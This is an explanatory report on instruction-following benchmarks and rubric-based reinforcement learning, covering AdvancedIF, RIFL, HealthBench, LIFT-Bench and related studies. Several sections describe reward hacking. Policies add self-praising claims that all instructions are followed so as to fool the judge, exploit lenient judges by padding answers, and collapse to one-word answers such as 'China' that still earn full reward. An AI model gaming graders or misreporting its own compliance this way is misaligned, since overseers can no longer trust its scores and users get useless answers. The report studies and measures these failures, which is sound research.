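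The experiment shows that a likelihood calculation, which takes little compute, can do about as well as a small or medium-sized judge when each can only add a bonus of 0.1. Whether likelihood is better than judgment in general remains untested. Yoon and colleagues didn't test the larger bonus and penalty that Pyatkin and colleagues used, IFDecorator's rule that the judge must accept a response, or a frontier model as the training judge.

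### Where IF-RLVR helped

IF-RLVR was harmful in some respects, but it also improved some scores. Yoon and colleagues tested the five models on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, whose criteria cover the content of an answer as well as its form. Of the 45 scores, nine per model, CALIF improved 40 over the base policy and IF-RLVR improved 14.

Six of those 14 improvements came from Qwen3-4B with thinking. Its pass rate on AdvancedIF rose from 41.1% to 44.6%, and the average share of constraints it satisfied on FollowBench rose from 76.3% to 80.1%. Perhaps planning an answer first lets a model learn from constraints while still answering the request. But because of the cost, Yoon and colleagues trained this model for three passes through the data instead of four, so it had less time to over-optimise. ComplexBench's format score, which is closest to what the checkers reward, improved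 in four of the five settings, including this one. Format was also the only measure on which IF-RLVR ever beat CALIF.

ComplexBench has a separate score for whether the answer is useful and factually correct, which it calls utility.

| Model | Before training | IF-RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.1 | 40.9 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 54.9 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 | 52.6 | 59.4 |
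| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 63.3 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 58.9 | 50.0 | 58.6 |

IF-RLVR lowered this score in all five settings, by between 0.7 and 10.2 points. It fell even for Qwen3-4B with thinking, which had improved on most of the other measures. CALIF stayed within one point of the base policy in every setting, above it in two and below it in three. This is expected, since CALIF takes its standard for a good answer from the base policy's own answers.

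## AdvancedIF, HealthBench and grading by expert checklist

An expert can set a higher standard than the base policy's own answers by listing what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. InFoBench (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) was an early benchmark of this kind. It splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions, and a model's score is the share that a judge answers with yes.

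Narrow questions leave the judge less to decide, but someone has to think of each one first. Some rubrics, such as AdvancedIF's, only restate the instructions in the prompt. Others, such as HealthBench's, also list content that the user needs but didn't explicitly ask for.

### Prompts and rubrics in AdvancedIF

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Meta benchmark of 1,645 prompts. An earlier version of the paper (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) names Surge AI as the vendor whose experts wrote the prompts and rubrics. The expert who wrote each prompt also wrote its list of up to 20 criteria, and other people reviewed the list. Surge AI also employs Mehta and colleagues, who criticised IFEval's validity.

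The prompts fall into three groups. In the first, a single message contains at least six instructions, for example about tone, length and what to leave out. In the second (carried context), the model must still follow instructions from earlier in a conversation. In the third, the model must follow a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it before the user's first message.

One carried-context example is about choosing karaoke songs. The rubric for the final answer has four criteria. Two come from the user's first message: the songs must be family-friendly, and there must be 10 to 15 of them. The second message adds that none may be by the Beatles, and the third that none may repeat an earlier suggestion. A program could count the songs and look for repeats, but it could not easily determine whether the lyrics suit children.

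AdvancedIF also includes a graded answer from the data used to train a judge. The user wanted a revised list of hikes in the Ozarks, a highland region in the central United States.

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Recommends 5 to 8 hikes in the Ozarks | met |
| Trail names in bold, italic and underlined headers | not met (bold only) |
| One to three short paragraphs per hike | met |
| Hikes ordered from shortest to longest time | met |
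| Time given at the end of each section | met |
| Time written in hours and minutes, in a set format | met |
| Two named trails from the previous answer replaced | met |

None of the criteria covers whether the trails are open or the times are right, which a hiker would care about more than underlining. He and colleagues left such matters out to test instruction following separately from factual accuracy. AdvancedIF covers many more kinds of constraint than IFEval, but a high score still isn't evidence that the content is true.

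The experts also kept only prompts where a model's final answer broke an instruction. This makes the benchmark harder than ordinary use, so a 75% pass rate doesn't mean users are disappointed a quarter of the time.

### Why long rubrics produce low pass rates

The hiking answer meets six of seven criteria. InFoBench's method would give it 86%, but AdvancedIF, like IFEval's prompt-level score, requires every criterion, so the answer fails. The two measures drift apart as rubrics get longer. If a model meets each criterion with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all *n* is

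$$P(\text{all met}) = p^n.$$

| Chance of meeting each criterion | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest average pass rate of the models that He and colleagues tested, at 77.9%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 74.7% and Claude 4 Sonnet at 63.8%. The last column below is this report's own rough estimate of the pass rate per criterion, calculated by running the formula backwards and assuming that every prompt in a group has the average number of criteria.

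| Group | Prompts | Criteria per prompt | GPT-5 pass rate | Estimated rate per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 402 | 7.44 | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Carried context | 736 | 6.08 | 73.9% | 95.1% |
| System prompt | 507 | 9.81 | 72.8% | 96.8% |

System prompts had the lowest pass rate because their rubrics are longer, but GPT-5 seems to have missed individual criteria most often in carried context. Reasoning helped here, unlike in the early IFEval experiments. He and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning, and all four did better at the higher level, by 2.4 to 7.5 points.

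More recent scores are available for ComplexConstraints, the benchmark by Mehta and colleagues. It has 75 public prompts with a total of 1,559 criteria, or about 21 per prompt. In June 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro led with a pass rate of 40.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 had 34.9%. With so few prompts, the margin of error on a single run is about 11 points, so the order of these three is uncertain.

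By the same estimate, a pass rate of 40.4% corresponds to meeting nearly 96% of the criteria, and GPT-5.4's pass rate of 4.9% corresponds to about 87%. A gap of nine points per criterion thus becomes one of more than 35 points per prompt. The wider gap is useful for separating strong models, and the pass rate is the right measure for someone who needs every condition met, such as a lawyer drafting a contract. For the hiker, the share of criteria met better reflects how useful the answer was.

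### How RIFL trains on rubrics

He et al. also used rubrics as a training reward. They trained Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model involved in the Arena dispute, with a method called RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning).

Experts can't write a rubric for every training prompt, so He and colleagues first trained a copy of Maverick on 20,000 to 30,000 expert rubrics, then used it to write new ones for about 10,000 prompts. They compared its criteria with the experts' on held-out prompts using an F1 score, which falls when the generator leaves out expert criteria or adds others. Training raised the score from 0.639 to 0.790, but the generated rubrics still didn't fully match the experts'.

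A second copy of Maverick became the judge. It first learned to imitate experts' written verdicts on about 5,000 prompts, then trained by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, where the reward was the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. He and colleagues report that agreement with experts, measured as an F1 score for whole prompts, rose from 0.515 to 0.728. The results for individual criteria are less impressive.

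| Judge | F1, whole prompts | Accuracy, single criteria | F1, unmet criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick, untrained | 0.515 | 84.6% | 0.506 |
| After imitation | 0.656 | 83.6% | 0.535 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 | 84.8% | 0.591 |
| o3-mini | 0.706 | 86.4% | 0.633 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.740 | 87.6% | 0.685 |

Training hardly changed the judge's accuracy on single criteria. It mainly made the judge better at recognising unmet criteria, which matters more when the judge supplies a reward, because a policy can learn to exploit anything the judge wrongly approves. Even the best judge in the table had trouble recognising unmet criteria, as judges did on IF-RewardBench.

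The policy gets a reward of 1 if the judge finds every criterion met and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of criteria met, and a mixed reward that averages the two. They report AdvancedIF scores of 58.1 for the all-or-nothing reward, 53.6 for the share and 55.7 for the mixed reward. The 55.7 looks like a mistake, because the three group scores behind it are 55.7, 53.3 and 49.5, whose mean is 52.8. With that correction, the mixed reward did slightly worse than the share alone, and scores no longer rise steadily as the reward gets stricter.

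### Flattering the judge

Early in the project, the policy learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The judge sometimes believed them.

One prompt asks for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party, with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the ordinary Maverick judge wrote the invitation, then repeatedly counted its exclamation marks and rewrote it until the output broke off, which left the response unusable. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge wrote a clean invitation and stopped. This is the better response, as He et al. say, but it contains ten exclamation marks, an error that a one-line program would have caught.

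To discourage such behaviour, He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, requiring the response to be complete and free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations. When asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, a policy trained without these criteria followed each joke with a note on which requirements it met and then started revising the set, while one trained with them wrote five jokes. He and colleagues say the criteria "fully address this issue" in their experiments, but they give only examples as evidence and did not count how often the problem occurred.

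The final model improved on every test they report.

| Benchmark | Maverick | After RIFL |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| Arena Hard v0.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| Arena Hard v2.0 | 30.9 | 31.7 |

The gain of 6.7 points on AdvancedIF is too large to come from the choice of prompts, but He and colleagues ran the training only once, so part of the gain may be luck. For this test they replaced the training judge with o3-mini, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned to exploit flaws in the training judge. The gain on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, amounts to eight of its 273 prompts.

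Maverick's win rates on Arena Hard, which covers ordinary open-ended requests, rose slightly after training on rubrics, whereas Tülu's AlpacaEval score fell by a third after training on constraint checkers. The models and training data differ too much for a direct comparison, but Maverick's results show that training a model to follow instructions doesn't have to make its other answers worse.

### HealthBench and weighted criteria

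OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a single field, health. It has 5,000 conversations between users and models, with 48,562 criteria written by physicians, or almost ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, communication and attention to the user's circumstances.

Physicians don't consider all mistakes equal, so each criterion has a number of points. Desirable features have positive points and undesirable ones have negative points. The judge decides whether each criterion is met, and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the score as

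$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of all criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive points}}.$$

Here is an example about venous dermatitis, a skin condition caused by poor circulation in the legs. The first three criteria are adapted from HealthBench, but the points and answers are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Long answer with an error | Short, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the common features | 5 | met | not met |
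| Explains that other conditions can look similar | 3 | met | not met |
| Advises seeing a health professional | 7 | met | met |
| Contains incorrect medical information | −6 | met | not met |
| Score | | 9/15 = 60% | 7/15 = 47% |

The long answer wins despite its error because it covers more. If the error is dangerous, this ranking is wrong, and a physician would need to set a larger penalty. With a penalty of −9 points, the long answer would score 40% and lose. A weighted rubric can reflect how serious a mistake is, but only if its author foresaw the mistake.

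The formula gives no points for avoiding an error. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a version that awards the penalty points whenever the error is absent. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the same answers from 21.2% to 47.4%. In the dermatitis example, an empty answer would score 0 under the original formula and 6/21, or 29%, under the new one.

Automatic graders seem to agree with physicians about as well as current judges can be expected to. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several models' verdicts with about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts on 100 prompts. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had macro F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria, between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as within the range of agreement between human graders on HealthBench. But they did not include GPT-4.1, which they used to grade HealthBench in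 their own experiments, and the graded answers came from older GPT-4 models.

### Transfer from ComplexConstraints

Mehta and colleagues tested whether training on expert rubrics improves a model on other benchmarks. They trained Qwen3-4B with step-by-step reasoning on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria. GPT-5-mini judged the responses, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

An all-or-nothing reward like RIFL's would probably have failed here. The untrained model met 57.9% of the criteria on held-out prompts. If its failures were independent, it would meet all 19 criteria of a typical prompt about once in 32,000 attempts, so every answer in nearly every group would have received zero reward. The choice between the two rewards thus depends on how long the rubric is and how strong the model is.

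| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, share of criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, pass rate | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge | 41.1% | 51.2% |

After training, the model met almost as many of the held-out criteria as an untrained Qwen3 model about 60 times its size, which scored 73.9%. The gains on the other benchmarks are more surprising, because the training prompts were all single messages. On AdvancedIF, the model improved most with system prompts, by 12.4 points. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of 20 requirements is the same skill whether they come in one message or over a long conversation.

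Surge supplied the prompts and rubrics for both AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints. Mehta and colleagues describe AdvancedIF as independently authored, with different people writing its rubrics, but the two sets may still share a house style that the model learned. MultiChallenge is better evidence of transfer because it comes from another team. Mehta and colleagues also caution that they trained only one model, and only once.

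Their advice to rubric writers explains part of what an expert adds. In one example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric that takes the request literally might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, so writers restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any criteria. They also test each criterion by editing a sample answer so that the correct verdict changes, then checking that the judge's verdict changes too.

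### The cost of writing rubrics

Rubrics take a lot of expert time to write but little effort to reuse, and training requires many more of them than evaluation. RIFL used 20,000 to 30,000 expert rubrics just to train its rubric generator. If each took an expert half an hour, which may be too low an estimate, 25,000 would take 12,500 hours, or about six working years. Experts also had to grade responses to about 19,000 prompts to train the judge. ComplexConstraints suggests that a small model can improve with about a thousand rubrics, though these are much longer and a second expert reviewed each one.

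Having a language model write the rubrics would avoid most of this cost. But Mehta and colleagues cite a study in which the same judge was about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with machine-written ones. Their employer sells human-written rubrics and so benefits from this finding, but RIFL's imperfect rubric generator also suggests that models write worse rubrics than people do.

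### What happens when the judge makes mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions to see how a judge's errors affect the model being trained. They ran the training twice in each field, once with GPT-4o-mini as a cheap judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

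At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria that all three panel members reject, weighted by importance. If the judge newly marks 20 equally weighted criteria as met and all three panel members reject 13 of them, the rate is 65%.

| Field | Training judge | Agreement with panel | Exploitation rate |
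|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate could rise even if the policy weren't exploiting the judge more, because a noisy judge changes some verdicts at random, and those changes make up a larger share of the new credits once the policy stops improving. The HealthBench scores are clearer evidence. With the weak judge, the medical model rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then slipped to 27.7%, while the training judge's scores kept rising. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. The weak judge therefore wasted part of the training, but the model still finished with a higher HealthBench score than it started with.

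The judges made three types of mistake, which were about equally common. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as by naming water but not carbon dioxide. They gave credit for claims that the answer only implied. They also accepted a related idea in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were almost the same. Shorter, more precise criteria might prevent the first type, though splitting a criterion too finely can reward parts of an answer that is wrong as a whole.

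The panel is not neutral either. GPT-4o-mini agreed with it much less than GPT-OSS-120B did, and in medicine the gap was more than nine points. When Mahmoud and colleagues used medical experts as the standard instead, the gap was only about four points (76.3 against 80.2). Some of GPT-4o-mini's disagreement with the panel may therefore reflect tendencies that the stronger models share.

Calling three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric *C* in the policy's prompt, sample answers *y*, and compare how likely the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

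$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big].$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the same quantity that CALIF uses. When Δ is close to zero, the policy writes much the same with or without the rubric. In all four runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 training steps of them, so a developer could stop training when Δ peaks.

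In the same experiment, the untrained model earned about 25% of the available reward from the panel in medicine when it saw only the question, and 75% when it also saw the rubric. After training with the weak judge, it never got above 38% when it saw only the question. The small model could therefore provide most of what the rubrics required, but it couldn't predict which points they would include. A low rubric score can result from poor guesses about the rubric's contents rather than a lack of knowledge.

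### Criteria that nobody wrote

Even a perfect judge would not help if the rubric left out something important. To test for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong judge. Three models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7.

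| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% was on correctness or on things to avoid. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The model included 26% of the safety disclaimers the rubrics called for at the start and 60% by the end, but it followed prohibitions slightly less often.

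The opposite happened under constraint checkers, where answers shrank to a word like "config". In both cases the policy produced what the grader scored, since the easiest way to avoid forbidden words is to write very little, while a long answer most easily satisfies a checklist of facts.

Longer answers contain more mistakes partly because they contain more claims. When a model met more of the content criteria on a given prompt, it also tended to make more incorrect claims, but the share of its claims that were incorrect hardly changed. The trained model may therefore not have become less accurate per claim, but a patient who reads the whole answer still sees more false statements.

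The instructions for the judges without a rubric also favored the shorter answers. Under those instructions, a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate response, and the judges had to rate conciseness, among other qualities, before giving the overall score. Human readers might have been more tolerant of length. But all three judges found more factual problems after training, so a preference for brevity doesn't fully explain the result.

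The training rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models, so the experiment provides limited evidence about expert checklists. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on HealthBench's prompts, using the same trained model. HealthBench has more criteria about errors and things to avoid, and these carry 22.5% of the weight. On its prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, from 4.64 to 4.41, although the answers still became longer and less accurate. This comparison tests how the criteria written by HealthBench's physicians measure the damage, but not whether training on them would have prevented it. Mahmoud and colleagues name adding negative criteria as a next step. Mehta and colleagues include a penalty term in their reward formula but set it to zero in their instruction-following experiment.

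Other researchers have proposed changes to the training process. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge known biases so that they can observe when the policy starts to exploit them. They use this setup to test an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking as the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another company. To reduce hacking, it leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the policy faces a changing list of criteria. This makes particular criteria harder to exploit, but it doesn't add any that the rubric's author forgot.

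*RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair rubrics before training begins. This more closely addresses the problem Mahmoud and colleagues found with the strong judge, which applied its criteria fairly accurately while the answers got worse. The two extra criteria from He and colleagues were a similar repair, but were added only after a policy had been seen to praise its own work.

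## LIFT-Bench and scoring the task together with its constraints

Expert checklists can cover the content of an answer, but training takes thousands of checklists and experts are expensive. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method from AI21 Labs, which develops language models. A language model writes the content requirements, and a single score covers both these requirements and the constraints checked by programs. AI21 released 784 tasks for evaluation (LIFT-Bench) and 34,258 for training (LIFT-Train) in October 2026.

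### Rules for one section at a time

Each task asks for a document on a topic from Wikipedia's list of vital articles. Most tasks come with an outline, and each constraint applies to one section of it. One example asks for an overview of the Ice Hockey World Championships, with sections on history, format and notable moments. The history section has four constraints:

- explore what the championships mean to the global ice hockey community
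- trace their origins back to the first official tournament
- use the word "tournament" at least three times
- be in German

An LLM judge (Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google) decides whether the text meets the first two, and programs check the other two. The judge and the programs receive only the history section. A checker that searched the whole document would pass a response that used "tournament" three times under notable moments and never under history.

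A German writer would normally write "Turnier", so the keyword rule forces an English word into German prose. The best section that follows the rule is therefore slightly worse than the best German section written without it, and this loss in quality is unavoidable in the sense used earlier. AI21's generator doesn't check a task's constraints against one another, so it produces some awkward combinations.

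Developers write rules for parts of a response. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) examined 1,232 prompt templates from software projects on GitHub. Of the 606 that set an output format, 68% also set rules for something nested inside it, such as one field of a JSON object.

### What a format-only answer earns

The score for a task with an outline is

$$\text{score} = 0.1 \times \text{mean(structure)} + 0.9 \times \text{mean(content)}.$$

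The structure group checks that the headings match the outline and that each section has at least one paragraph. The content group holds everything else. Its name is misleading because it includes the program checks on language, capital letters, keywords and emojis as well as the judged requirements.

Goldstein and colleagues say that an answer that follows all the format rules but has no real content scores "close to zero", but their formula gives it a much higher score. Suppose the whole ice hockey document has the same mix of constraints as its history section, and every answer below follows the outline.

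| Answer | Judged requirements | Program checks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good history in German, "tournament" three times | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Good history in English, "tournament" three times | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.775 |
| German filler, "tournament" three times | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.55 |
| English filler, no keyword | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0.10 |

The German filler earns more than half the marks. It would do about as well on most other tasks, because the generator draws similar numbers of judged and checked constraints. If the generator draws evenly from its permitted ranges, a format-only answer should average between 0.5 and 0.6 in every part of the benchmark. Only an answer that reproduces the outline and does nothing else scores close to zero.

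The score still ranks the answers sensibly, which matters more for training. If these four answers form a group, GRPO's adjusted scores are +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. Training then favours the useful English section over the German filler, which it slightly discourages. If the reward included only the program checks, the filler would tie with the best answer.

Accuracy is not scored separately. The judge sees a short description of the section, one requirement and the text, and gives a rating from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 counts as a pass. A history that gave the wrong year for the first official tournament might well pass, since the requirement is only to trace the origins.

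### Results for 17 models

LIFT-Bench also has 180 "flat" tasks, which have no outline. Their constraints apply to the whole response, as in IFEval, and their score is the average over the content group. Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models on all 784 tasks, with eight responses per task. The table gives the averages for nine of the models.

| Model | Tasks with an outline | Flat tasks |
|---|---|---|
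| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strongest models are close to the maximum score when they have an outline, so these tasks will soon stop separating them. No model scored above 0.85 on either set of flat tasks. GPT-5.5 ranks first with an outline but is only level with GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, on flat tasks. The margins of error on the flat averages are about three or four points, so the order from Qwen3.8 to GPT-5 nano is uncertain, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are clearly ahead of GPT-5.5.

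The low scores on flat tasks are surprising because these tasks have far fewer constraints. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with at most ten constraints, every model except Qwen3.8 still did significantly worse on the flat ones. The missing structure group explains little of this gap, since adding a perfect structure score would raise GPT-5.5's flat average only from 0.71 to 0.74.

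This may be partly because some rules get harder to follow as the text gets longer. A writer can easily use the word "cards" three to six times in a paragraph, but keeping to that limit in a long document about cards means avoiding the word almost everywhere. Goldstein and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The LIFT-Bench paper tested whether rules elsewhere in a document distract a model from the section it is writing. It compared sections with the same number of constraints while the rest of the document became more demanding, in up to three steps. Each step lowered the section's score by only about 0.4% for Kimi K3 and 1.5% for GPT-5.5, but by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. Smaller models seem to have trouble keeping the rules for different sections apart.

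Mao and Chen found the opposite pattern three months earlier on IFHierBench, which also attaches constraints to parts of a response. Its 600 prompts have up to three levels of nesting, and programs check every constraint. GPT-5.5 passed 86.7% of the prompts without nesting, 49.3% of those with one level and 35.3% of those with three. IFHierBench requires every constraint to hold, and an error in an outer layer, such as invalid JSON, fails everything inside it. LIFT-Bench gives partial credit and mostly requires headings and paragraphs. The two results suggest that a simple outline helps a strong model and that a deeply nested format does not. Because the benchmarks differ in both scoring and format, the results don't show whether rules for parts of a response are harder in general.

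### Answers that shrank to one word

In the more important experiment, Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on IFTrain, the checker-only data that Pyatkin and colleagues created alongside IFBench, and separately on LIFT-Train. Every ten steps, they sampled 200 answers to prompts not used in training.

With IFTrain, the median answer fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and 18 by step 390, while the reward rose to its maximum. The share of answers that had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 reached 28.5% by step 180 and 38% by step 390. With LIFT-Train, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer under 30 words scored 0.8 or higher.

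One of the IFTrain prompts asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Xinhai Revolution, the uprising that ended imperial rule in China, with no word used more than four times. The trained model answered "China" and received the full reward. Another prompt asked how many ways four non-negative whole numbers can add up to 20 and required nested quotation marks. The correct count is 1,771, but the model wrote increasing numbers in quotation marks until it reached 427, and again received the full reward.

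The next table shows scores on five benchmarks after 180 steps, in percent.

| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each dataset mainly improved the benchmark that resembles it. LIFT-Train's gain of 0.8 points on IFBench amounts to two or three prompts out of 300, so the model hardly improved on unfamiliar checkable constraints. The 39.9-point gain on LIFT-Bench is hard to interpret because the training and test tasks came from the same generator and had the same judge, Gemma. Some of that gain may reflect what Gemma accepts.

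AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are the fairest of the five tests because neither LIFT-Train nor IFTrain imitates them. Training on LIFT-Train raised scores on them by 0.9 and 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, while training on IFTrain lowered them by 1.8 and 0.8. These results are much stronger evidence that LIFT-Train does no harm than that it improves instruction following in general.

Yoon and colleagues found some independent evidence that training on IFTrain does harm. After they trained Qwen3-1.7B on IFTrain and IFEval constraints, its pass rate on AdvancedIF's single-message prompts fell from 18.1% to 12.4%. With CALIF, their likelihood-based fix, the pass rate rose to 19.3%.

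### Whether the content requirements prevented the collapse

Goldstein and colleagues attribute the length and relevance of the answers to the content requirements. This is plausible, but LIFT-Train differs from IFTrain in several other ways that could have the same effect.

Most LIFT-Train tasks ask for a document with several sections, and the structure checks require a paragraph in each. An answer of fewer than 30 words could hardly score 0.8 on such a task, so there were almost certain to be no short, highly rewarded answers. IFTrain's prompts come from ordinary requests, some of which have short answers. The fall from 114 words to 18 is still alarming, because the answers before and after training were to the same kind of prompt.

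The constraints differ as well. A model can easily satisfy a limit on how often any word may appear by giving a one-word answer. AI21's generator can add constraints of the IFTrain type, but the released tasks don't include them. LIFT-Train's programs check things like language and keyword counts, which are less likely to reward very short answers.

The rewards also differed. In this experiment, an IFTrain answer earned 1 if it met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues gave credit for each constraint. The harsher rule probably wasn't the main cause, because Yoon and colleagues also gave partial credit and their models still learned to write answers like "config".

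To narrow the possible explanations, Goldstein and colleagues trained a model on only the flat tasks from LIFT-Train, which look like IFEval prompts and have no outline, but whose reward still includes judged content. They report that the answers didn't collapse, though they give no lengths for this run, so the outline can't be the whole explanation. But the topics were still encyclopedic subjects that call for long answers, and the constraint types still differed from IFTrain's.

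A better test would keep LIFT-Train's prompts and remove only the judged requirements from the reward. If answers then collapsed, that would show that the content requirements had been preventing it. Goldstein and colleagues don't report such a run. IFDecorator came closer by training the same model with and without IntentCheck, and the model took far more shortcuts without it. That result and the flat-only control make the explanation likely, but the size of the effect in LIFT-Train is unknown.

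Whether the training tasks had an outline mattered less. Goldstein and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen3-32B on different mixtures of tasks. Training only on tasks with an outline raised its score on flat tasks from 0.604 to 0.805, and training only on flat tasks raised its score on outlined tasks from 0.691 to 0.798. Training on both kinds did best, scoring 0.896 on flat tasks and 0.919 on outlined ones. Ordering the tasks from easy to hard made no difference.

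### A lenient judge

Goldstein and colleagues compared Gemma's verdicts with human labels for 305 judged constraints. The judge had a macro F1 score of 0.73 and was usually too lenient when it erred. It accepted 45 of the 78 answers that people had marked as failures and rejected only six of the 227 they had accepted. The sample was a deliberately balanced mix of cases, so these rates may not hold across the benchmark, but the near-perfect scores of the best models are probably somewhat too high.

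When the judge received the full prompt and the whole document, it accepted 68 of the 78 failures and its F1 score dropped to 0.54. Showing it only the relevant text helped more than switching to a better judge model, which is a strong practical reason to attach constraints to sections.

It is hard to say how much a score of 0.73 matters for training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with a range of judges. Gemma 4 31B was among the best training judges on HealthBench. Agreement with frontier models didn't reliably predict how well training went. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.37 on HealthBench, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. Training with a Qwen3-8B judge, which had an F1 of about 0.76, made the model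 worse.

Plesner and colleagues measured agreement with other language models instead of people, so their F1 scores aren't comparable with LIFT's. Their results suggest that a mediocre judge can still be useful in training, but don't show that this one was good enough. A judge that accepts weak content can still tell a history of ice hockey from the word "China", but it may be much less able to steer a model from an adequate history to a good one.

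### MOSAIC and keeping the two scores apart

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) take almost the opposite approach in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*. Their benchmark, MOSAIC, is meant to measure compliance independently of how well the model does the task. They work at the bank Capital One and have in mind models that form one step in a larger software system, where a good summary can be useless if it breaks the required format.

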